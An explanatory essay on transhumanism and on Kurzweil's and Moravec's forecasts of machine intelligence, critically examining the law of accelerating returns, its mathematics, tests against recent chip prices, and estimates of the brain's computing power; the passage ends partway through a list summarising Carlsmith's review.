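# Kurzweil's Singularity and Moravec's Robot Descendants: Transhumanist Arguments about Minds, Machines and the Future of the Human

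## Transhumanism, Kurzweil and Moravec

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, such as ageing, disease and the fixed capacity of the brain. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, are two of the writers most closely associated with its claims about computers. Kurzweil argues that humans will merge with machine intelligence by about 2045. Moravec argues that robots will succeed humans as the leading form of intelligent life, and that people should regard these robots as their children. Both assume that a mind is a pattern of activity that something other than a brain could carry.

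The Oxford English Dictionary added the word "transhumanism" in 2008. According to *OED adds "transhumanism"* (2008), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, its definition begins "A belief that the human race can evolve beyond its current limitations". This wording covers only what is possible. Transhumanists also believe that humans should evolve in this way, which requires a separate argument. Someone could, for example, find Moravec's forecast entirely convincing and still be appalled by it.

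### From Huxley to the Extropians

The British biologist Julian Huxley, first director-general of UNESCO, popularized the word "transhumanism". Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits him with what appears to be its first use, in a 1957 book, but the word is older. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016), a French study of the term, traces Huxley's use to a 1951 lecture and mentions a suggestion that he had come across the word in the work of the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall, who used it in 1940.

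Huxley meant something rather different by transhumanism from what most people mean now. In *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015), he compares humanity to someone who has suddenly become managing director of evolution without applying for the job. The job is to realise human possibilities as fully as possible, and his means are education, a better social environment, a population policy and techniques of spiritual development, with no role for machines. Dunér, in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025), describes the project as a "religion for the future" that joined the humanist idea of a human essence to an evolutionary view of the species. Huxley's formula was "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Kurzweil and Moravec later disagreed, roughly, over whether man would remain man.

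The technological strand also has other sources. In 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that people would use genetics to make themselves healthier and cleverer, and in 1929 J. D. Bernal speculated about bionic implants and the colonisation of space. In 1962 Robert Ettinger launched cryonics, the idea of freezing people until medicine can repair them. According to Bostrom, people with such interests stayed in separate groups until Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 ("extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy). The institute's email list brought the groups together. More also wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. His own version, extropianism, had a clear libertarian flavour at first, which he later toned down.

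Bostrom took part in the history he chronicles. In 1998 he and the British thinker David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to free the movement from a reputation for cultishness. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) set out the association's principles. Its current version, which the organisation Humanity+ adopted in 2009, has eight short points. The declaration favours wide personal choice about enhancement and extends moral concern to any future "artificial intellects". It also warns that "not all change is progress" and that new technologies could destroy most of what people value.

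Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec was among the 22 people who wrote the Declaration, and none of its points commits a transhumanist to their forecasts. Bostrom reports that transhumanists disagree about whether any sudden transformation is coming. He adds that their programme does not depend on the more radical technologies, since drugs that improve memory or genetic tests on embryos would already give transhumanists plenty to pursue. Transhumanism could therefore continue even if both men's predictions failed, and its success in medicine would do little to confirm them.

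One criticism of transhumanism applies to both Kurzweil and Moravec. The website Critical Posthumanism points out that transhumanists treat humanity as both the agent and the object of enhancement, which hides the question of whose idea of enhancement prevails, and in whose interest. Appeals to individual choice only partly answer this question. When Kurzweil writes that "we" will merge with our technology, "we" includes people who will own the technology, people who will only use it and people who would rather not use it.

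### Two careers

In 1965, at seventeen, Kurzweil appeared on American television to play a piano piece composed by a computer he had built. He studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and in 1974 started a company that developed the first software able to recognise printed text in any normal font. In 1976 he combined this software with a flatbed scanner and a speech synthesiser to make a tabletop-sized reading machine for blind people. The musician Stevie Wonder was the first user of the production model, and a later conversation with him led Kurzweil to build synthesisers that imitate acoustic instruments. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012 to work on natural language understanding.

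His forecasting grew out of this trade. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, recalls noticing in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. An inventor who starts today has to design for the components and the market that will exist in several years, so he began to chart how quickly processors, memory and communications were improving. The charts then took on a life of their own, and he has published them, with the conclusions he draws, in a series of books:

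- *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990, though Kurzweil dates it 1989) combines a history of artificial intelligence with predictions, and ends with machines whose intelligence nobody can tell from a human's.
- *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is about life after that point.
- *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is the fullest statement of the argument.
- *How to Create a Mind* (2012) presents a theory of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers.
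- *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) returns to the forecasts of 2005 and keeps their two main dates.

Moravec was born in Austria in 1948, the same year as Kurzweil, and took his first degrees in Canada. He came to the subject through work on robots that had trouble crossing a room. For his Stanford doctorate, finished in 1980, he worked on a cart that carried a television camera and navigated obstacle courses under the remote control of a large computer. That year he joined Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where he developed new ways for a robot to represent the space around it, including three-dimensional grids that record which parts are occupied. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, a company that makes self-navigating robots.

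Moravec's reputation as a futurist rests on two books. *Mind Children* (1988), from Harvard University Press, soon appeared in several other languages. *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* followed around the start of 1999 and extended its argument. His article *After Life* (1989) is a short version of the first book, and much of it concerns wheels, grippers and finding an object on a cluttered table. He thought the quickest route to intelligent machines was to build robots that must see and move in the real world, and to add abilities a few at a time, much as evolution did with animals.

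### What each man claims

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and its effects so deep that human life is irreversibly transformed. He argues that information technologies improve exponentially, so computers will acquire first the hardware and then the software to do what a brain does, by about 2029. Such machines would combine the human ability to recognise patterns with existing strengths of computers, such as exact recall and the rapid transfer of skills between machines. Microscopic robots in the capillaries of the brain would connect people's neurons to computers. The biological part of a person's intelligence has a roughly fixed capacity, but the artificial part would at least double in power every year and eventually do most of the thinking. Kurzweil calls this a merger and maintains that "future machines will be human, even if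 they are not biological".

Moravec starts from the history of life, in which genes accumulate information slowly, learning does so faster, and culture faster still, especially once it has machines to work with. He argues that when human-built minds match our own, culture can "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots" and continue without biology, as our artificial descendants design still cleverer descendants of their own. Humans who are disappointed to be "grandly upstaged" could move their minds into machines too. Moravec imagines a robot surgeon that simulates a patient's brain layer by layer, cuts away each layer once the simulation matches it, and finally connects the finished program to a new body. He expects that people who have made this move will not remain the old kind of person for very long, because they will rewrite their own programs and exchange memories until most of what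 they remember comes from other people's lives.

Kurzweil expects us to become the machines and civilisation to remain human, whereas Moravec sees the machines as our heirs, and individual humans may or may not go along with them. Kurzweil does not present this difference as a dispute. He says that *Mind Children* "came to a similar conclusion" to his own first book, and he thanks Moravec for reviewing the manuscript of *The Singularity Is Near*. Their accounts also end in much the same way, with intelligence spreading outward from the solar system and turning ordinary matter into something that thinks.

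Kurzweil and Moravec differ even less about what happens to people who decline the technology. Kurzweil expects superhuman intelligences to look after them as "devoted servants", using a trivial portion of the available intellect. Moravec pictures these people staring at machines that explain their discoveries "in baby-talk". In both accounts, unmodified humans no longer have much say in what happens next. The two still disagree about how many people will make the transition and whether "human" is still the right word for what results.

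### Four questions that are easy to run together

Arguments about the two men tend to slide between four questions:

1. Will machines match human abilities?
2. Can a mind run on a machine?
3. Would a copy of your mind be you?
4. Would the outcome be good?

The question about abilities concerns intelligence, which here means the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. Observers can test this from outside. Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain rather than only reacting to damage, or seeing red rather than only sorting objects by colour. At least in principle, a being could have much of one and little of the other. A newborn baby can solve very few problems but presumably feels a good deal. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but hardly anyone supposes that it felt pleasure at winning.

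Success at the tasks humans do would not by itself show that a machine has a mind in the full sense. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a person questions a machine and a human through a text link; the machine passes if the questioner cannot reliably tell which is which. Bostrom notes the long dispute over whether passing would show that a computer thinks, and says that whether and when computers will match people at general reasoning matters more for practical purposes. That seems right for forecasts about jobs or power, but it is less helpful to someone considering uploading their mind to a computer. Moravec sometimes fails to separate what a machine can do from what it experiences. In *After Life* he says that machines of the late 1980s have "mental lives as rich as those of insects", but he supports this by comparing processing power and storage capacity, which are evidence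 of what a machine could compute but not much evidence of what, if anything, it experiences.

Philosophers who think that a machine could have a mind usually rely on functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of. From this they derive substrate independence, the claim that the same mind could run on neurons or on silicon. Even if they are right, a conscious computer model of your brain that is convinced it is you could still be a new person with your memories. Moravec points out that the program could go into several machines at once, giving "two or more thinking, feeling versions of you", and it is hard to see how you could be both. His answer is pattern identity, the view that preserving the pattern preserves the person. Kurzweil, who calls himself a "patternist", holds something similar. In the surgery story, however, Moravec addresses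 the patient as "you" from the first incision until the new eyes open, so a reader who accepts the pronoun has already assumed that the patient survives, before seeing any argument for it.

Whether the outcome would be good is a further question. People might survive the transfer but end up in a world worse than this one. It is also possible that no one would survive and that the machines would flourish, which some would consider a good result and others the worst imaginable.

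Kurzweil's thesis depends more heavily than Moravec's on whether machines can be conscious and whether a person can survive becoming one. Moravec's forecast that robots will take over requires only that machines outperform us. His offer to bring humans along also requires that the machines be conscious and that the person survive, and his wish that we think of the robots as children would lose much of its appeal if they felt nothing. Kurzweil claims that we will become something new by merging with machines, which would be false if the artificial part of the merged mind were unconscious or if the person faded out as it took over.

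### Exponential growth

Both forecasts depend on exponential growth, which people tend to misjudge. A quantity grows linearly if it increases by the same amount in each period, and exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in each period. A quantity that starts at A and doubles every T years reaches A × 2^(t/T) after t years. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million.

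Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake where water lilies double in number every few days. After months of watching, the owner sees that they cover less than 1 per cent of the surface. He goes on holiday for a few weeks and returns to find the lake covered and his fish dead. Seven doublings multiply the lilies by 128, enough to spread from 0.78 per cent of the lake to all of it, and the last doubling covered half the lake in a few days. Over a short period, an exponential curve looks almost straight. Kurzweil thinks this is why even experts project the current pace of change forward and underestimate future change.

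Kurzweil also says that technology is now reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive. This is more doubtful mathematically, because a plain exponential grows by the same proportion at every moment, and the apparent bend moves if the graph's vertical scale changes. Such a curve also never becomes infinitely steep, as Kurzweil acknowledges. Lilies stop doubling once they have covered the lake, so past doublings alone do not show how many more will follow.

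## The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects computers to keep improving because he thinks evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially as each stage provides the tools for the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) starts from positive feedback, in which each stage of an evolutionary process produces methods that help create the next. For example, DNA made faster evolutionary experiments possible, and engineers use today's computers to design the next generation. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of progress rises exponentially, along with what he calls the returns of the process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness.

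When a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it. Kurzweil argues that this investment produces a second level of exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The result is a double exponential, whose doubling time keeps getting shorter.

Kurzweil accepts that no technology improves forever. He argues that a particular method, or paradigm, follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow at first, then rapid, then levels off as the method reaches its limits. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives the example of vacuum tubes. Around 1960 engineers could no longer shrink the tubes and still maintain a vacuum, but transistors were already selling in portable radios and could replace them. On his account, as a method nears its limits, pressure grows for a successor and more money goes into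 research to find one. Long-run growth is therefore a series of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens.

His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, which shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy at different dates. The chart begins with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census and runs through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Kurzweil estimated that this price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, describes only the last of these five paradigms. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

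This is probably the best part of Kurzweil's case, since computing kept advancing through four changes of method. But four is a small sample, and the law doesn't guarantee that the next method will be ready when it is needed. The chips that run AI systems in 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits, though some have memory stacked in layers, so the fifth change has been partial at best.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

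Kurzweil's most striking claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Suppose that the rate doubles every ten years, and count the starting rate as one year of progress per year. After t years the rate is 2^(t/10), and the total for the century is the area under that curve:

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14.43 × 1,023 ≈ 14,800 years

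Kurzweil gets a larger figure because he also lets the doubling time shrink. A small reduction would be enough, since a constant doubling time of nine and a half years already gives about 20,000 years of progress. If the rate had also doubled every ten years during the twentieth century, that century would have contained only 14 years of progress at the 2000 rate. Kurzweil's estimate is 25 years in the 2001 essay and 20 in the 2004 one, which makes sense if the rate took longer to double in the past.

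Kurzweil's arithmetic is fine, but it is unclear what he is measuring. His ten-year doubling refers to the rate of "paradigm shifts", such as the spread of the World Wide Web, and someone has to decide what counts as one. In 2004 he said that the growth is in "order", meaning information that fits a purpose. He distinguishes order from mere complexity, because a simpler theory can fit its purpose better than a complicated one. The distinction seems sensible, but he gives no unit for order, so nobody can check whether it doubles in ten years or in fifty. The law is much easier to test for price-performance, which does have a unit.

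### The model and its algebra

The 2001 essay includes a simplified mathematical model of computing. V is the power of computers per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build them, and N is spending on computation. With C1 and C2 as constants, the model comes to two equations:

V = C1 × W

dW/dt = C2 × N × V

Better knowledge gives better computers, and knowledge grows in proportion to the total amount of computing that people pay for. If N is constant, W grows as an ordinary exponential. (Kurzweil writes the second equation as an integral starting from zero, which strictly implies that there is never any knowledge at all, because the process needs some to begin with.)

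Kurzweil then lets N grow exponentially, and prints this solution:

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

Kurzweil's expression is an exponential in t squared, not the double exponential he calls it. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). Its growth rate rises linearly, as it would in the model if spending grew linearly instead of exponentially. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, repeats the t-squared result.

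The equations themselves do have a double-exponential solution. Write N = N0 × e^(gt), where g is the growth rate of spending, put C1 × W in place of V, and divide both sides by W:

(1/W) × dW/dt = C1 × C2 × N0 × e^(gt)

The left-hand side is the rate of change of ln W. Integrating from 0 to t, with W0 as the initial stock of knowledge, gives:

ln(W/W0) = (C1 × C2 × N0 / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

W = W0 × exp[(C1 × C2 × N0 / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)]

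The exponent now grows exponentially, and V grows the same way because it is proportional to W. Kurzweil restated the model as differential equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, and reached a solution of this form. The error in 2001 therefore barely weakens the law.

A bigger problem is that the result depends on knowledge growing in exact proportion to existing knowledge. Suppose instead that it grows in proportion to W^φ, while spending still rises exponentially:

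- If φ is less than 1, so that advances get harder as knowledge accumulates, W ends up growing as an ordinary exponential, at the rate g/(1 − φ).
- If φ is exactly 1, W grows as a double exponential.
- If φ is greater than 1, W reaches infinity at a finite date.

The double exponential thus arises only under exact conditions, and Kurzweil needs some reason to think that they hold. He calls his assumptions conservative, arguing that independent innovations multiply one another's effects. Rescher's law, which Sandberg mentions, is evidence against him. It holds that first-rate scientific findings accumulate with the logarithm of investment, so exponentially growing investment produces only steady progress.

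Sandberg also asks why spending should grow at a fixed rate regardless of knowledge. If better computers make the economy richer, and a richer economy buys more computers, the model goes to infinity. Moravec explored a family of models in which computers speed up the growth of knowledge directly, many of which also went to infinity. Kurzweil rejects such results because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are finite, and because the historical data look to him like a double exponential. Those are decent reasons for preferring one equation to another, but if he chose the equation because it matches the trend, it is not independent evidence that the trend will continue.

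### Testing the fitted curve

Kurzweil also fits a curve to the historical machines. It gives the calculations per second (CPS) that $1,000 buys in a given year:

CPS per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
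| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.91 years |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 0.88 years |

Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023. In 2001, he put that power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The computing power that $1,000 bought in 2023 fell short of this.

The curve has the same mathematical form as the corrected solution of the model, so it should show how fast spending grew. Its inner exponential grows by a factor of 3.4 in a century, or about 1.2 per cent a year. In 2005 Kurzweil put the resources available for computation at about one trillion dollars a year. If they had grown by a factor of only 3.4 over the preceding century, the world would have been spending nearly 300 billion dollars a year on computing in 1905. Actual spending must have grown far faster. Either knowledge responds very weakly to extra spending or something else explains the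 trend, and in both cases the model does not account for the curve.

Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards assume the kind of calculation that a neural network needs, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculation, particularly on partly analog hardware. The printed formula has no jump at 2000, so it is unclear how it includes this saving. He also does not specify the numerical precision, which matters when comparing the curve with later chips, because a chip can do more calculations per second when each number uses fewer bits.

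Nvidia's H100, one of the most sought-after AI chips of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 calculations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Assuming a price of about $30,000, $1,000 bought some 3 × 10^13 calculations per second at 16 bits, or 7 × 10^13 at 8 bits. The curve's value for 2023 is about 160 to 320 times higher, and it had passed these levels by 2015 or 2016. Gaming cards gave more calculations for the money, but not enough to close the gap. Since the H100 is built for low-precision neural-network arithmetic, its figures should already include much of the saving that Kurzweil hoped for.

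This is still a huge improvement. If the curve was about right for 2000, the H100 figures imply a doubling roughly every 1.6 or 1.7 years since then. The comparison uses only one chip at one price, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that exponential growth continued without the second exponential, the acceleration. The curve rises another tenfold by 2026, when a $30,000 chip would need to perform more than 3 × 10^18 calculations per second to match it.

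Kurzweil did not always rely on the curve. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of how he dates the Singularity, he predicts in the main text of the 2005 book that $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The fitted curve in the book's appendix reaches that level in 2026.

### Do the S-curves themselves flatten?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, argues that the whole cascade will level off. His starting point is something like a population of rabbits in a fenced field, which grows in proportion both to the number of rabbits and to the room left for more. This gives the logistic function, the standard S-curve:

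X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a × (t − t0)))

M is the ceiling, t0 the midpoint and a the steepness. Far below the ceiling, the curve is nearly exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculates that the two differ by 15 per cent only when the S-curve has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling. Data up to that point might show no sign of a limit, even though the quantity can grow only about another sevenfold. Cumulative oil production in the United States fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951, then fell below it.

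Kurzweil replies that when one method saturates, another replaces it. Modis answers that small S-curves sit inside larger ones, which also saturate. In *there will be no singularity extended*, Modis (2011) adds that periods of slow growth separate successive curves, so a cascade of methods would not produce the smooth runaway growth that Kurzweil expects.

Modis must be right in principle that growth of this kind ends somewhere, but his own examples show how hard it is to find the ceiling in advance. He fits one S-curve to world population since 1900, which is already flattening, and another to population since the time of Christ, which has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people. He estimates the uncertainty on the second ceiling at up to 75 per cent either way. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent within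 ten years, with a lull before any further surge, but most of the world's population is now online.

Sandberg points out that the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. Anything that needs a fixed amount of matter or energy per unit therefore cannot grow exponentially forever, though knowledge may be an exception. Kurzweil agrees that matter and energy have a maximum capacity for intelligence, but says that his models do not approach it this century.

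In *Appendix L*, a supplement to a book on human enhancement, Bess objects that Kurzweil's reasoning soon becomes absurd if the time needed for each step keeps shrinking, from 14 years to 7 and so on. If the time halved at every step, progress would indeed become infinite after 28 years. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, an amount of progress that takes 14 years at first then takes about 7, then 4.7, then 3.5, and the total time grows without limit. Bess's practical worry, that real growth runs into obstacles long before it reaches such extremes, does not depend on this arithmetic.

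### Who chooses the milestones?

Kurzweil's claim that all of history is accelerating relies on a chart of turning points since the Big Bang. Much of the data came from Modis, who gathered 302 events from about a dozen timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones, ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Modis admits that he supplied the dates for one timeline himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a third was an assignment a biology professor had posted for his class.

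To turn the dates into a measure of change, Modis assumes that all the milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the change a milestone introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. Milestones that lie close together then count as rapid change by definition. The result therefore depends on whether milestones really have become more frequent or people just remember more of the recent ones. Modis takes the second possibility seriously. A friend told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and Modis wonders whether anybody will have heard of either in a thousand years.

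Charts of this kind plot the gap between events against their distance from the present, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues on his blog, The Technium, that such a chart will seem to converge on "now" whenever somebody draws it. A scholar in 1900 could have listed the printing press, the steam engine, the telegraph and the telephone, and concluded that history was converging on 1900.

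Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the milestones. The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic curve predicted the next one in 2033. In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the milestones due by 2018 appeared and treats this as confirming his view.

This confirmation is weaker than it seems. In his exponential fit, change multiplies by a constant factor with each milestone rather than each year, so the gaps shrink towards zero and infinitely many milestones arrive by about 2023. That curve has clearly failed, but Kurzweil's ten-year doubling is much slower and never reaches infinity. A defender of Kurzweil could also say that recent AI is a milestone and that it came well before 2033. There is no agreed way to decide what counts as a milestone, which is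 a good reason not to base a law of history on such a series.

### From computers to everything else

Kurzweil says that the law "applies to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". His measurements come mostly from information technologies, including memory, communications and DNA sequencing. His favourite example is the genome project, which critics had calculated would take thousands of years at the sequencing speeds available when it began. It finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

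The LessWrong post *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* includes the complaint that Kurzweil picked his examples and left out technologies that break the law, and the fair response that this complaint is not much use without specifics. Modis gives two examples, the speed of cars and the thinness of pocket calculators. Both stopped improving because nobody demanded more, although engineers had not run out of ideas. Growth in price-performance needs buyers as well as inventors, and Kurzweil simply assumes that spending will keep rising.

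Broader economic data are also a problem for Kurzweil. Sandberg describes work by the economist Robin Hanson, who modelled estimated world production over two million years as three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The growth rate was roughly constant within each period, and Sandberg notes that this contradicts the claim that growth has been accelerating recently. In Hanson's model the economy speeds up in rare jumps, and he thinks another could come this century. The evidence therefore does not exclude the kind of transformation Kurzweil expects, but it suggests that we could not predict the date by extending a smooth curve.

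Kurzweil can fall back on the narrower claim that information technologies improve exponentially. That claim has much better support, but it is no longer a law of evolution, and he would need separate arguments to show that cheap computation will lead to longer lives or tiny robots in the bloodstream.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's forecast in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves argue that none of these is likely by 2045, and that understanding the brain in detail by then would require a massive acceleration of science.

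Allen and Greaves do not expect that acceleration, because of what they call the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more neural variation they find, so understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more". In the model above, this corresponds to a φ of less than 1 for neuroscience, which weakens the feedback that drives the law.

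Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complains that Allen appears not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cites only the 2001 essay. Allen objects that such laws work until they stop working, and Kurzweil replies that Allen has confused a single paradigm with the longer trend. He compares the trend to the laws of thermodynamics, since nobody can predict the path of one gas particle but the gas as a whole is highly predictable. Similarly, he argues, individual inventions are unpredictable but overall price-performance follows a steady path. The analogy is weaker than he suggests, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of an enormous number of particles, whereas Kurzweil has five paradigms and a handful of industries.

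Kurzweil also argues that the brain is less complex than critics suppose. The genome contains far too little information to specify every neural circuit separately, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, and scientists can learn a pattern once and apply it many times. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that each circuit needs its own explanation, but it does not show that the patterns are easy to find. A short set of instructions can be very hard to work out from what it produces, and an adult brain also contains a lifetime of learning that was never in the genome.

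The AI systems that have improved most since 2011 came from something closer to the third route. Engineers trained them on large amounts of data, using a lot of computing power and only a little neuroscience. The complexity brake is therefore less of an obstacle to capable machines than Allen and Greaves supposed, but it remains a serious obstacle to copying a particular person's brain, because computing power cannot replace knowledge of what to copy.

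## How much computing equals a brain

Using falling computer prices to predict when brain-like machines will arrive requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Brains don't execute instructions, so any estimate needs a rule for converting brain activity into computer operations, and Moravec and Kurzweil chose different rules. Both estimated brain-equivalent computing, the computing power that should be enough to do what a human brain does, given the right program.

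### Moravec's retina

Moravec started with a part of the nervous system whose job engineers could already program a machine to do. The retina is a sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, half a millimetre thick and less than a square centimetre in area. It sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, for example whether it contains an edge or something moving, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to work out one such result, so the retina does the work of:

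1,000,000 fibres × 10 results a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions a second

How much bigger the brain is than the retina depends on what you measure. In the 1988 version of the argument, Moravec noted that the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. He picked 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10^13 instructions a second for the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) scaled by volume alone and got 10^14, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). His figure for the retina hadn't changed, so the whole tenfold increase came from the scaling factor.

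Moravec defended the change in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), an exchange with his readers. He argued that evolution could build two small neurons or one twice the size with the same materials and energy, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. Sandberg objected that the retina is a flat, highly optimised structure, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more. Moravec accepted that the retina is not typical and that his figure could be wrong in either direction.

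Sandberg also thought that counting neurons would show Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second to be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his own figures imply that it is too large. They give the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would put the estimate at 10^12 to 10^13.

### Kurzweil's connections

Kurzweil ignored what any part of the brain achieves and counted its components:

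10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second

This figure is 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 estimate and 200 times his 1998 one, mainly because Moravec was estimating the computing needed to replace a function, and a programmer who only needs the same result can take shortcuts. Moravec (1998) points out in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* that 10^14 instructions a second allows only 1,000 a second for each neuron. That is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

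Moravec's method has the advantage of not requiring us to know how neurons work. When a reader suggested that tiny structures inside neurons might also compute, Moravec replied that the retina's output already includes the contribution of every mechanism in it. This reply is good as long as we know everything the retina does. If the retina also does something the vision programs left out, the estimate of 100 instructions per result is too low.

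Sandberg based his own count on signals between small columns of cortical neurons and got 10^16. Moravec was unimpressed by such counts because the brain's structure may force it to do a lot of switching for a modest result. In his view, it is "the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". That seems right if the goal is a capable machine, but copying a particular person's brain may require copying some of the switching too.

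Kurzweil later made a similar distinction in his 2005 book. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he estimated that matching what the brain's regions do would take 10^16 calculations a second, but that emulating the components would take about 10^19. The higher figure assumes some 10^16 events a second at synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, with each event taking about 1,000 calculations. More detailed copies could need far more computing. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports that in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 operations a second, depending on the level of detail.

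### What a factor of 2,000 costs

Kurzweil says that errors of several orders of magnitude in his estimate would move his dates by relatively few years. His estimate and Moravec's first one differ by a factor of 2,000, or about eleven doublings. Those doublings would take 11 years if price-performance doubles every year and 22 if it doubles every two. Kurzweil says in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, which implies a doubling roughly every 1.4 years. At that pace, eleven doublings would take about 15 years.

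An error of 15 years hardly matters to someone asking whether machines will ever match brains, but it matters a good deal to someone who has named a year. The delay is much longer for copying a brain in detail. Going from 10^16 to 10^25 operations a second takes about 30 doublings, or 30 to 60 years at one or two years per doubling, and the exponential trend would have to last all that time.

In the 2024 book Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14, the same as Moravec's 1998 figure. (In a Science Friday interview about the book he said "about a trillion", which is 10^12 and looks like a slip.) He had earlier forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing around 2023. The computing that an H100 chip provided per $1,000 was hundreds of times less than his 2001 estimate for the brain, but it is within a factor of about three of the new one. The lower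 estimate may well be better, but it is also the main reason the forecast now looks nearly right.

### Carlsmith's review and later estimates

The most careful survey of the question is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith measures computing in FLOP/s, meaning arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part. These are not the same as Moravec's instructions, so comparisons are only good to an order of magnitude or so. He considers four methods:

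- **Mechanisms.** Estimate the cost of modelling neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.
- **Functions.** Scale up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did. He gives this less weight, because he is unsure how much computing would fully replicate the functions in question, what the relevant part of the visual cortex is doing, and how far the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some neural-network models of retinal neurons point to higher numbers, but he treats these as weaker evidence still.
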